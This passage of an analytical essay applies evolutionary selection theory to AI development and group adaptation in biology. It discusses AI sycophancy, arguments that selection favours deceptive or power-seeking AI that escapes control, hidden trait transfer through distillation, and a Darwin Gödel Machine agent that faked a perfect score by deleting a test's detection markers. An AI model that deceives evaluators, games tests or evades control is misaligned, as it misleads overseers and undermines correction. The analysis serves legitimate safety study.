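The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy, partly because a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the main reward signal. Genes can interact in the same way, as in Moran's model, so choosing the best version of each part separately does not guarantee the best whole.

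No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By OpenAI's account, sycophancy arose in training and the release process failed to remove it, so choosing the most popular of many variants does not fully explain the sycophancy. The A/B test may still have helped the sycophantic model reach release, since people often approve of being agreed with. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about behavior block a launch. A model that would have passed in April could therefore fail later, so the quantity being maximized changed between rounds of selection.

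### Population-based training

In population-based training, an algorithm makes such choices repeatedly while several networks train at once. Each network has its own hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that gradient descent does not adjust. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the method, which repeats four steps:

1. Train each network for a while by gradient descent.
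2. Measure its performance.
3. If a network is doing poorly compared with the others, overwrite its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one.
4. Change the copied hyperparameters at random, then resume training.

*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) uses the word "fitness" for the performance measured in step 2. In the theorems' sense, a network's fitness depends on how many networks carry its settings after step 3. Suppose four networks have learning rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the first overwrites the last. Their fitnesses are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average learning rate changes by −0.075, from 0.25 to 0.175, which equals the covariance of fitness and learning rate.

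Neither paper tests the method against Grafen's assumptions, but for hyperparameters it meets most of them. Networks have distinct offspring (assumption 1), all are scored on the same performance measure (6), and apart from chance, only copying changes the average setting (3). Inheritance is unbiased (2) if the random changes have no preferred direction, but the 2017 paper also allows the algorithm to draw new settings from the original range, which biases offspring toward the middle of that range. Assumption 4 depends on whether the random changes can reach every setting. Assumption 5 holds only partly, because a network's survival depends on how well its rivals perform. Gardner and Welch's proposal to treat the current mix of types as part of the environment could accommodate this for a single round.

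Assumption 2 fails for the weights, as it does whenever gradient descent trains a network, so correspondence III holds only for the hyperparameters. If all the networks perform equally well, the algorithm does not favor any hyperparameter settings, but gradient descent keeps improving the weights.

Even for hyperparameters, success in each round does not guarantee the best final network. The 2021 paper calls population-based training greedy because it can produce worse networks than good hand-tuned schedules, which often keep the learning rate high for much of training before lowering it. Suppose a network with a low learning rate scores 72 at the first comparison and one with a high rate scores 70. The algorithm overwrites the second network, although it would have reached 85 by the end of training and the first will reach only 80. Correspondence V correctly gives the direction of change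 in that round, but it cannot account for the later scores.

### Natural selection or domestication

Hendrycks argues that evolution will shape AI systems even though people build them, because Lewontin's three conditions will hold: different users will want different systems, later systems will copy or imitate earlier ones, and the more useful ones will spread. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, meaning behavior that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, even if the system has no selfish intention. A company whose AI agent follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" may outcompete one whose agent never breaks it. Competition between companies and between armed forces would then spread agents that deceive people and seek power.

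Lewontin's conditions do not determine the direction of change, so Hendrycks must also claim that the systems people adopt will be deceptive or power-seeking. The maximization theorems add little to his argument. Hendrycks counts imitation and redesign as retention, since the Price equation requires only similarity between successive versions, whereas Grafen's proofs require separate parents and unbiased inheritance. But his warning doesn't depend on maximization, because if deception helps a system spread and its successors inherit it, deception will become more common even if no system is close to an optimum.

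Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but compare it to domestication. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. Engineers make large, deliberate changes and borrow from one another's designs, and people decide which systems to develop and release. Biologists commonly call a species domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and domestication has often produced the opposite of selfishness. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience, for example, and people often kill aggressive ones or prevent them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich do not equate "domesticated" with "safe", since an army could breed AI systems for lethality. They also agree that systems that went "feral", copying themselves without supervision, could be very dangerous.

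Lewontin's conditions and the Price equation apply to selection by breeders as well as to natural selection, and Grafen's proofs would too if their assumptions held. But human control changes which traits raise fitness. If the theorems applied to domesticated AI systems, these systems would appear designed to be chosen by developers, and they would seek to survive or gain power only where that helped them to be chosen.

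Developers also control AI systems more completely than breeders control animals. *Evolution of Peromyscus leucopus Mice in Response to a Captive Environment* reports an experiment in which researchers bred captive mice to spend less time on repetitive flipping and gnawing. Flipping almost disappeared within five generations, but mice that flipped more tended to have more young, and reproduction in the selected line fell sharply. In lines without this artificial selection, flipping became much more common. The breeders were therefore selecting against a trait that the animals' own fertility favored. A model that cannot copy itself has no fertility of its own, so its reproduction depends entirely on developers' decisions.

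Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI system might understand how people select it and hide its selfishness. They reply that this presupposes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. A Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but, as they acknowledge, it does not address the risk from a system that acquires a selfish motive during training.

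In the abstract of their April 2026 *PNAS* paper, reproduced by The Living Library, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. They expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, but they also doubt that breeding will remain safe. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers have selected for traits that do not affect their control over an animal's reproduction, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help the systems escape control.

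In terms of the breeder's equation, this is a correlated response. If ability and resistance to control tend to occur together, selecting for ability will increase both, even if nobody wants more resistance. The argument depends on a positive correlation, and the dispute is largely about whether one exists.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, doubts that AI must become harder to control as it becomes more capable, since chess programs have far surpassed human players without doing so. The example is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent may be able to write code and use other computers. Boudry is more persuasive about the number of selectors. Müller and colleagues object that users, hobbyists and competitors can all modify models with freely available weights, which looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that thousands of separate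 breeders also produced crops and dogs, and that their different aims make it less likely that a single type of AI will take over. When selectors have different aims, there is no single maximand, so assumption 6 of the theorems fails for the whole population of models, even if it holds for the models each selector develops.

Boudry also examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry considers it breeding because humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents the program picks. *Quillette* published a version of the essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and *PNAS* later published a condensed one.

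Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that developers can evaluate complex AI systems only by their behavior, which limits their ability to find rare, catastrophic failures. In our own example, a model fails disastrously on one prompt in 100,000. A test of 10,000 prompts would have about a 90% chance of missing the flaw, yet if 500 million people then sent one prompt each, the model would fail about 5,000 times. Most models with this flaw would pass the test, so it would do little to select against the flaw.

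Boudry concedes in *What Does AI Want?* that judging systems by behavior carries some risk, but notes that breeders did the same for thousands of years. This shows that breeding can work without knowledge of genes, but it doesn't answer the point about rare failures, because a dog, unlike a model, isn't copied into millions of homes. Boudry also argues that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone, since its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that laboratories select against deception in later releases. If detected deception reduces a model's chance of having successors, undetected deception avoids that penalty. But selection alone would need many rounds to build up a trait this way, and so far laboratories have had few rounds and have changed their criteria between them.

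Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but warn that such abilities could allow an ecosystem to form. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds to recognize when a system has become evolvable enough to require controls. Grafen's first three assumptions suggest some things to measure, such as whether copies have distinct descendants, how faithfully those descendants inherit differences, and how much of the change in a population comes from unequal copying.

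Feral AI systems would meet the first of these assumptions better than any laboratory's models do, but they would probably violate the fifth. Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, has produced parasites and parasites of parasites. The success of these parasites depends on how common their hosts are. Attempts to remove feral systems would also favor those best at evading removal, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Each new defense would change which systems did best, so even this kind of AI evolution, the most Darwinian, might never settle at an optimum.

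## Inheritance from one model to the next

The effects of developer selection accumulate over several rounds only if later models inherit the advantages of the selected ones. Developers can train a copy of a model's weights further (fine-tuning), train another model on its outputs (distillation), combine its weights with those of other models (merging), or build a new system from its code and methods (redesign).

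Grafen's second assumption, that offspring inherit differences between their parents without systematic bias, can fail in two ways. Suppose two models score 60 and 70 on some trait. If their successors score 65 and 75, the difference is still 10 points, but the average has risen by 5 points without any selection, which adds a transmission term to the Price equation. If both successors score 65, heritability is zero, and choosing the higher-scoring parent does not produce a higher-scoring successor. Researchers have measured resemblance between models for other reasons, so the comparisons with Grafen's assumption below are our own.

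### Fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its parent, so inheritance is perfect at first. Training then moves the child in whatever direction lowers its loss, so the overall change from parent to child is biased.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. One tree begins with an IBM language model that has 146 descendants. Eighteen of these are its direct children: five fine-tuned versions and 13 quantized copies, which store the weights with less precision. Only two, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. Quantized models seldom have descendants in other families either, so some of the most faithful copies contribute little to later generations.

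To measure resemblance, Laufer and colleagues compared the words in each model's metadata, a short record of features such as its task, license and languages. Models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs. But two fine-tuned models with the same parent resembled each other more, on average, than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If a parent has ten traits and two change at random in each child, each child shares eight traits with its parent, but two siblings share about 6.4. If the same two traits change in the same way in every child, siblings share all ten.

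The changes tended to go in one direction. A child's license differed from its parent's in 15% of about 320,000 cases, and its task differed in 23%. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licenses in an order that matched 84% of the license changes, mostly from restrictive licenses to permissive ones. A similar ordering of tasks matched 95% of the task changes. Children also listed fewer languages than their parents, with a drift toward English, and their documentation was about half as long.

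Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure and developers' habits explain these trends. In the Price equation, however, a change between a parent and its own child belongs to the transmission term. Selection would appear as models with some licenses having more children than models with others. Metadata is an imperfect guide to inheritance because a developer can change a license without altering the model. Siblings may also look alike partly because developers use the same software to describe them. About 30% of derived models have documentation with phrases such as "automatically generated".

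According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7% of downloads from Hugging Face go to models that have been through two or more rounds of derivation. Selection has therefore had few generations to build up a trait in most of the open models that people download.

### Distillation

In distillation, a teacher model writes responses and developers train a student to imitate them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that the student can inherit traits that are not apparent in the responses, and named the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers and train a student on the rest. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its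 favorite animal much more often than it did before training.

Cloud and colleagues had little success transferring traits between unrelated models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much transfer depends on relatedness, using versions of a small language model that differed in their random initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The last column shows how much more probability a student gave to the teacher's preferred animal, counting only students that scored higher than every control.

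| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

This kind of inheritance therefore doesn't require the student and teacher to come from the same model, but it is much stronger when they do. However, when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage from this shared origin.

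Inheritance can also be imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's trait, as well as the trait itself. The experiments included preferences for 30 colors.

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile artifact of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights of a much smaller model, so LoRA cannot be essential. Nief and colleagues have stronger evidence that the effect depends on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

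In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer owls and had it write 30,000 number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the sequences that passed a filter, and used this student's numbers to train the next student. Across three lineages, the first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals, their first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%.

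After the first step, the trait lost about 10% of its strength per generation. To offset this, selection would have to raise the trait's average strength by about 11% every generation. Typical lineages may lose more, since Vo and colleagues chose two of their three lineages because a large share of the teachers' output passed the filter. Among eight teachers that all mentioned owls every time, this share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Teachers that score the same on a test can therefore differ greatly in how much they pass on.

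The trait also persisted in the models' internal activity when it did not appear in their answers. Vo and colleagues measured how far each model's internal activity had moved from the original model's in the direction typical of owl-loving teachers. In the tenth generation, the shift was still 57.5% as large as in the first teachers. Without their standing instructions, these students never mentioned owls, but part of the shift remained. When the researchers added an amplified version of each student's shift to the original model, it mentioned owls in an average of 18.9% of its answers across the three lineages, even without the instructions.

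A person can likewise carry a recessive gene without showing its effects. Developers who select only on visible behavior could not select against such a trait in a model that does not express it. Vo and colleagues did not test whether a model that never expresses the trait can still pass it on.

### When traits grow stronger

A trait could also become stronger with each generation. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy and superstitious optimism, and repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' outputs. When every round restarted from the original model, traits usually persisted or faded. Only 12 of the 270 runs that trained models on free-form documents made the trait stronger. Small changes in setup could also affect whether a trait grew. In separate runs that trained models on answers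 to users' questions, superstitious optimism grew in some cases with 24 initial examples but nearly vanished with 26.

Traits grew reliably when the weights carried over from one round to the next and training favored the latest model's responses over the original model's. There was no selection among models, so the growth belongs entirely to the transmission term. Roe and colleagues set the direction of change in this experiment by assuming that users always prefer the newer responses. Even so, restarting from the original weights removed almost all of the growth, which suggests that inherited weights let small shifts accumulate.

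### Merging

A merged model has two or more parents. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction and find that merging is much rarer than other ways of deriving a model.

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. If we credit each parent with half of the child, every weight passes on without bias, as Grafen's second assumption requires. But averaging blends the parents' weights, and a merged weight of 0.5 cannot separate again into the 0 and 1 that produced it. Genes remain distinct, so a person with one copy of the sickle-cell gene can pass it on intact. If developers merged models in random pairs, the variance of each weight would halve in every generation, and selection would soon have little variation to act on unless further training restored it.

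Performance can also change systematically when the weights do not. In the earlier example of a loss with two valleys, the floors are near 0.96 and −1.04. Their average, −0.04, is close to the top of the hill. The loss there is about 0.99, compared with 0.29 and −0.31 for the parents. Genes A and B caused the same problem in Grafen's example of optimal parents with suboptimal offspring. The merged Kikuyu speech model did almost as well as its best parent, as one would expect if all its parents were in the same valley.

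### Harris's tree of programs

Redesign can remove any resemblance between a model and its predecessor, since a system built from revised code need not share any of the old weights. Harris considers the extreme case, in which AI systems write the programs that replace them.

Biological mutations are mostly small, random and approximately reversible. A self-designing AI could change almost everything in one generation. It would also be very unlikely to return to an earlier design, because a terabyte of memory can hold any of about 10^(2.4 trillion) different programs. Harris therefore represents evolution as an infinite tree that starts with one program and branches to possible successors, with no path back to an earlier program.

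The model has two main quantities. Q_nm is the probability that program m designs program n, which depends on how m runs and is outside human control. The fitness f_m is the amount of computing power that people allot to m's descendants, so people control reproduction, as in domestication. Each generation follows from the last:

amount of n = sum over all m of (Q_nm × f_m × previous amount of m)

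Fisher's theorem no longer applies because every successor may be a large mutation, so the transmission term can outweigh selection. In Harris's simplest example, each program designs exactly one successor. The population is always just the latest program, so selection has no variation to act on. If each successor has half its predecessor's fitness, average fitness falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and toward zero. Gradient descent also works on a population of one, but it calculates each step to reduce the loss, whereas nothing in Harris's tree makes a successor better than its parent.

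### The lineage exponent

Since a program's descendants may be nothing like it, its own fitness is a poor guide to its long-term success. Harris uses the lineage exponent instead. Let Z_n(s) be the total amount of program n's descendants after s generations, starting from one unit of n. Then

g_n = limit of Z_n(s)^(1/s) as s grows without bound

This is the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation. It equals the geometric mean, over the generations, of the lineage's average fitness.

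Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage leads by 3 units to 1. After four generations, B's leads by about 3.4 to 3, and after ten by about 38 to 3. The exponents are 1 for A and 1.5 for B. Grafen's maximand, which counts only the next generation, would be higher for A.

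Harris proves that a program's descendants cannot have a higher exponent than the program itself, because its lineage includes theirs. If every program has an exponent, any branch whose exponent falls below the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population. But some programs have no exponent. For example, if a lineage's fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in blocks that lengthen fast enough, its average growth rate never converges.

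### Preservation and locking

Harris considers two conditions that limit the damage from bad successors. In both, η is a fixed probability greater than zero, and f\* is the upper limit of fitness among the programs that the original program's descendants can reach.

Under η-preservation, every program has at least a probability η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. The geometric mean of the population's average fitness then cannot settle below ηf\*, but average fitness need not converge. In Harris's counterexample, a main line of programs always has fitness 1, and a fraction η of each main-line program's successors continue it. If η is 0.5, the other half start side branches, whose starting fitness can alternate between 0 in one generation and 0.5 in the next. Programs with fitness 0.5 pass it on to half of their successors, and the rest have fitness 0. The population's average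 fitness ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.625 forever. Programs with fitness 1 are always present but never take over, because half of their successors leave the main line.

Under η-locking, every program has a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and whose only descendants are further copies of itself. Harris proves that if f\* is also finite, average fitness converges to f\* and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to f\*. Locked copies never lose fitness through a bad design, so a fitter group of them outgrows a less fit group exponentially. If two groups start at the same size with fitnesses of 1.9 and 1.5, the fitter one is more than 100 times as large after 20 generations.

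This result requires fitness to have an upper limit. Without one, a new program can be so fit that its descendants far outnumber all earlier locked copies, even if most of those descendants have zero fitness. If such programs keep appearing, a large part of the population can be unfit again and again.

Locking gives at least part of the population the faithful inheritance that Grafen assumes. With locking, Harris obtains something close to MAX-D, the claim about progress toward an optimum that Birch found missing from Grafen's proofs. The optimum is only the best fitness that the lineage can reach, and each program's fitness must stay constant. Laboratories do not clearly meet these conditions. They store old checkpoints, but a stored checkpoint does not multiply as a locked copy does. OpenAI also changed its release criteria after one bad update, so a model's fitness may not stay constant.

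### Selection for deception

Harris also considers AI systems that can gain resources by deceiving the people who evaluate them. In this version, fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and from deception. The two evolve independently, so a deceptive system is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. With η-locking and bounded fitness, both contributions converge to their highest reachable values.

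If capability can contribute at most 3 and deception at most 1, total fitness can approach 4 only if both approach their limits. A program with a total of 3.9 must get at least 0.9 from deception. Harris tentatively recommends allotting resources by objective measures, such as performance on a computational task, because human judgment rewards systems that merely appear useful. Objective measures could remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators, though they would not prevent systems from exploiting flaws in a test.

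This result depends on the assumption that deception always adds to fitness. If evaluators often caught deceptive systems and cut off their resources, deception could lower fitness and be selected against. High average fitness also doesn't guarantee safety. If a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, the expected harm may remain enormous even when such programs are extremely rare.

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. The AI systems in it do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to one another's strategies. They also cannot adapt the design of their successors to the current population or to human behavior. Because every program has one parent and no path leads back to an earlier program, the tree excludes merging and the partial reuse of earlier systems, both of which are common in software.

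### Directed variation

Harris's tree includes no mechanism that makes an AI system good at designing successors. Lo and Zhao (2026) assume in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that an AI system can improve on itself, and they calculate how much faster a population then adapts.

In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and in each generation only one of the actions produces offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action matches the probability that the action succeeds. One action's probability of success then rises permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. Only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new optimal way, and the rest lose growth. Lo and Zhao simulated how many generations the population needs to reduce this loss to 1% of its initial size:

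- Darwinian evolution takes about 145 generations. Behavior never changes within a lineage, so the population must wait for the rare, well-adapted lineage to spread.
- Lamarckian evolution takes 22. The other lineage learns, closing 10% of the gap to the optimum in each generation, and its offspring inherit the improvement. The biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that organisms pass on traits acquired during their lives.
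- Agent-directed evolution takes 6.2. Before learning, each generation also tries out a variant that closes a random share of the gap, up to half. If it tries ten variants and keeps the best, the time falls to 3.9.

Learning and search both belong to the transmission term. As they bring the two lineages closer to equal fitness, selection has less effect. A population of AI systems could therefore adapt very quickly with hardly any natural selection.

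Part of this advantage comes from Lo and Zhao's assumptions that learning and search always move toward the optimum and that the Darwinian population receives no new mutations. With these numbers, learning must close more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation to beat Darwinian evolution in the long run. Kruijssen's random mutations are better suited to unpredictable changes and helped most when the models drifted about as fast as the environment did.

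Directed variation can also move a lineage away from the optimum. Suppose the optimum is 0.6 but an evaluator gives 0.7 the highest score. Starting from 0.4, the learning lineage improves until it reaches 0.6, then gets worse as it continues to 0.7, although its score rises throughout. By Lo and Zhao's formula, the growth it loses relative to the optimum is about 28% as large at 0.7 as it was at 0.4. Testing more variants only gets the lineage to 0.7 sooner.

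Natural selection eventually corrects the error in this model because a rare lineage still behaves optimally and reproduction depends on real success. That lineage would need roughly 400 generations to grow from one individual in 10,000 to half the population. If a laboratory used the same faulty evaluator to decide which models to copy, selection would not correct the error.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

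In the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang et al., 2025), a language model repeatedly rewrites AI agents from an archive. The system combines directed variation with selection among parents.

The system meets Grafen's first assumption, because each agent is a separate program with identifiable descendants. It meets the sixth as long as every agent faces the same tests. The fifth holds only in part, because an agent's score depends on its own code but its chance of becoming a parent also depends on the rest of the archive. The fourth would hold only if the language model that rewrites the agents could produce every useful design.

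The system departs most from the theorems in how agents inherit code. Code that the language model leaves alone is copied exactly, but the model rewrites the rest to improve it, so the second assumption fails. The third is doubtful too, because the language model can add techniques it learned elsewhere that no earlier agent used, much as immigrants can bring new genes into a population.

The archive protects against the steady decline in Harris's single line of descent, because a parent remains available even if every successor is worse. Like a locked copy, an archived agent never changes, but it does not multiply and its offspring are altered versions of it, so Harris's convergence theorem does not cover the system.

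People set the agents' fitness largely by choosing the coding tests, as Boudry points out, but an agent that can interfere with a test can take over some of this control. Lo and Zhao describe a test meant to detect agents that pretended to have used a tool. One descendant earned a perfect score by removing the markers the detection relied on, without fixing the underlying problem. Harris recommends automated tests of this kind, but the score would have misled anyone who trusted it.

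## When the proofs extend to groups

An insect colony, like a team of AI agents, can look as though it was designed as a unit. Grafen's proofs for individuals do not cover such groups, because their fifth assumption excludes social behavior. In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen instead treat the whole group as the agent. Members of a group may then help or harm one another, as long as one group's behavior does not affect another group's success.

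### The group as a maximizing agent

Gardner and Grafen imagine a large population divided into groups of equal size. The genotypes of a group's members together determine the group's phenotype, such as the shape of a nest. The phenotype determines the group's expected reproductive success, which is the average number of surviving offspring per member, ignoring crowding that affects all groups equally.

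In the optimization program, the strategy is now the group's phenotype and the maximand is the group's expected reproductive success. Gardner and Grafen took this maximand from earlier work on superorganisms, their term for groups with adaptations of their own. They suggest that another quantity might work for more kinds of group, much as inclusive fitness did for individuals, but they do not propose one.

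They also argue that earlier writers confused group selection with group adaptation. Group selection is the part of gene-frequency change that arises because some groups leave more offspring than others. Group adaptation is design, meaning that selection has shaped a trait as if to maximize the group's fitness. Group selection can occur without group adaptation. If some groups happen to contain more sharp-sighted animals, those groups will leave more offspring, so part of the selection for good eyesight takes place between groups, even if each animal's eyesight helps only that animal.

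As with individuals, adaptation does not imply optimality, and a group can also benefit from a trait that evolved for some other reason.

### Selection between and within groups

In 1972, Price published a version of his equation that separates the two levels. With unbiased inheritance,

expected change in mean p = Cov(group's mean w, group's mean p) + average over groups of Cov(w, p) within each group

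In a simple example, four individuals form two groups of two. Group A contains a carrier of some gene (p = 1) with fitness 0.8 and a non-carrier (p = 0) with fitness 1.6. Group B contains two non-carriers, each with fitness 0.8. The mean fitness is 1, and a quarter of the individuals are carriers.

- Between groups: group A has a mean fitness of 1.2 and a mean p of 0.5, while group B has 0.8 and 0. The average of fitness times p is (1.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0)/2 = 0.30. Subtracting the overall mean of p, 0.25, gives +0.05.
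- Within groups: in group A, the average of fitness times p is 0.8/2 = 0.40, and the product of the two means is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.60, so the covariance is −0.20. In group B, p does not vary and the covariance is zero. The average is −0.10.

The total is −0.05, so carriers fall from 25% to 20% of the population. For example, the gene might make a carrier feed its neighbor. The neighbor then does twice as well as anyone in group B, while the carrier does no better than they do, so the gene becomes rarer even though it helps its group.

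A group version of Fisher's theorem has the same problem. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, shows that selection raises average group fitness by an amount equal to the genetic variance in group fitness only if there is no selection within groups. Otherwise, selection can favor traits that make groups less fit.

### Clonal groups

If the members of each group are genetically identical, p does not vary within a group, so the within-group term is zero for every gene. All six correspondences then hold, as they do for individuals. A single genotype determines the whole group's phenotype, so a better genotype produces a better group as soon as it appears.

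An animal's body grows from a single cell, so its cells are a clonal group, apart from new mutations. Gardner and Grafen point out that a clonal group can count as a superorganism even if none of its members are sterile.

### Repression of competition

The within-group term is also zero if all members of a group have the same expected reproductive success, even when their genes differ. In the example, suppose the members of group A share its success equally, so each has a fitness of 1.2. The between-group term is still +0.05, but the within-group term is now zero, so carriers rise from 25% to 30%.

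The condition requires only that group members have equal expected success. It would still hold if they drew lots and only the winner bred. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, usually works like such a lottery, a fair one, among the genes in a body.

Correspondences I, II, III and V hold in these groups because their proofs require only that the within-group term be zero. IV fails because the variants needed for a better group may never meet. Suppose each member of a pair leaves 1.0 offspring if both are residents, 1.5 if both are variants and 0.9 if the pair is mixed. If variants make up 1% of the population and pairs form at random, 99% of variants are paired with residents. A variant then leaves about 0.91 offspring on average and a resident about 1.00, so the variant declines even though pairs of variants do best. It would spread only if it already made up more than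 a seventh of the population. In clonal groups, variants would always be paired with other variants and would spread from the start.

VI fails along with IV. A population of resident pairs has neither scope nor potential for selection, yet every pair is suboptimal.

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, doubt that this separates groups from individuals. Grafen's fourth assumption already allows an individual several mutations at once. If one equally allows several members of a group to mutate together, IV holds. Okasha and Paternotte accept that this assumption may be less plausible for groups, but consider that an empirical matter. The two cases still seem to differ, because an asexual individual passes on its whole combination of mutations, whereas the members of a successful group may end up in different groups in the next generation.

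### The general case

Gardner and Grafen prove none of the six correspondences for groups whose members differ both genetically and in expected success. These include groups of partial relatives, such as siblings, because relatives who differ genetically can still compete.

Correspondence V fails for groups A and B, where the covariance with group fitness gives a change of +0.05 but the true change is −0.05. Correspondences I and III fail when every group contains one carrier with fitness 0.8 and one non-carrier with fitness 1.2. All the groups then do equally well, but carriers drop from 50% to 40% of the population.

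II can fail too. Suppose the best pair consists of two helpers who leave one offspring each. A selfish variant paired with a helper leaves 1.4 offspring and the helper leaves only 0.4, which lowers the pair's average to 0.9. When the variant is rare, almost every selfish individual is paired with a helper, so the variant spreads through a population of optimal groups.

Gardner and Grafen recognize that selection within groups is never entirely absent in nature, but they think biologists can still treat a group as an agent where such selection is negligible. It may be negligible in some species, but it clearly isn't in most. If the two members of group A had fitnesses of 1.15 and 1.25, for example, the within-group term would be −0.0125 and the total +0.0375. A prediction based on group fitness alone would get the direction of change right but overestimate its size by a third.

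### Policing as a cause of group adaptation

In honeybee colonies, workers police one another by eating eggs that other workers have laid, which removes almost all competition within the colony. Gardner and Grafen argue that this policing is a cause of group adaptation, not a product of it. Selection acts to maximize group fitness only after something has suppressed competition within the group, so the maximization of group fitness cannot explain the mechanism that suppressed it.

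They explain policing as an adaptation of individual workers. A worker may be more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. In that case, eating other workers' eggs helps spread its own genes.

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, Sober and Wilson object that selection between groups can begin before any group is a superorganism. If groups whose members punish cheats do better than other groups, punishment can spread even though it harms the punisher. They would call the result a group adaptation.

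In *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, Clarke finds no inconsistency in either side of the dispute. Sober and Wilson call a trait a "group adaptation" whenever selection between groups dominated its evolution, while Gardner and Grafen require selection within groups to be absent or negligible. Under Sober and Wilson's looser definition, policing can be a group adaptation.

The maximization theorems need the stricter definition. Selection between groups may outweigh selection within them for one gene but not for another, so a group could evolve both punishment and traits that harm the group. Such a group would have some useful traits but would not behave as if it were maximizing its fitness.

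### Colonies with sterile workers

The 2009 model leaves out the groups that biologists first called "superorganisms". It assumes that all members of a group belong to the same class when biologists count them, but an ant colony can have a queen that reproduces and workers that never do. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) extends the proofs to colonies with one queen and completely sterile workers.

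The model weights each class by its reproductive value, the probability that a gene picked at random in the distant future descends from that class. This value is 1 for queens and 0 for workers, so a colony's p is its queen's p, and there is no selection within the colony, however much the workers differ.

Gardner had already used reproductive value to argue that the growth of a tumor is not selection within the body in this sense. A tumor's cells normally die with the body and leave no long-term descendants. Transmissible cancers, such as the facial tumors that Tasmanian devils spread by biting, are the exceptions, and Gardner regards them as separate parasites.

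Twyman and Gardner consider three ways in which genes might control a colony's phenotype:

- Queen control: only the queen's genes matter. All six correspondences hold, and the workers are in effect part of the queen's own phenotype. Twyman and Gardner include this case to explore the logic, not as a realistic description of insects.
- Worker control: only the workers' genes matter. All six again hold, but V holds only trivially if the queen and workers are unrelated, because the genes that improve the colony may then never reach the next generation.
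- Shared control: both sets of genes matter. All six hold, but selection can act on the workers' contribution only if they are related to the queen.

Under worker control, the selection term has three factors:

effect of workers' p on colony fitness × relatedness × variance of queens' p

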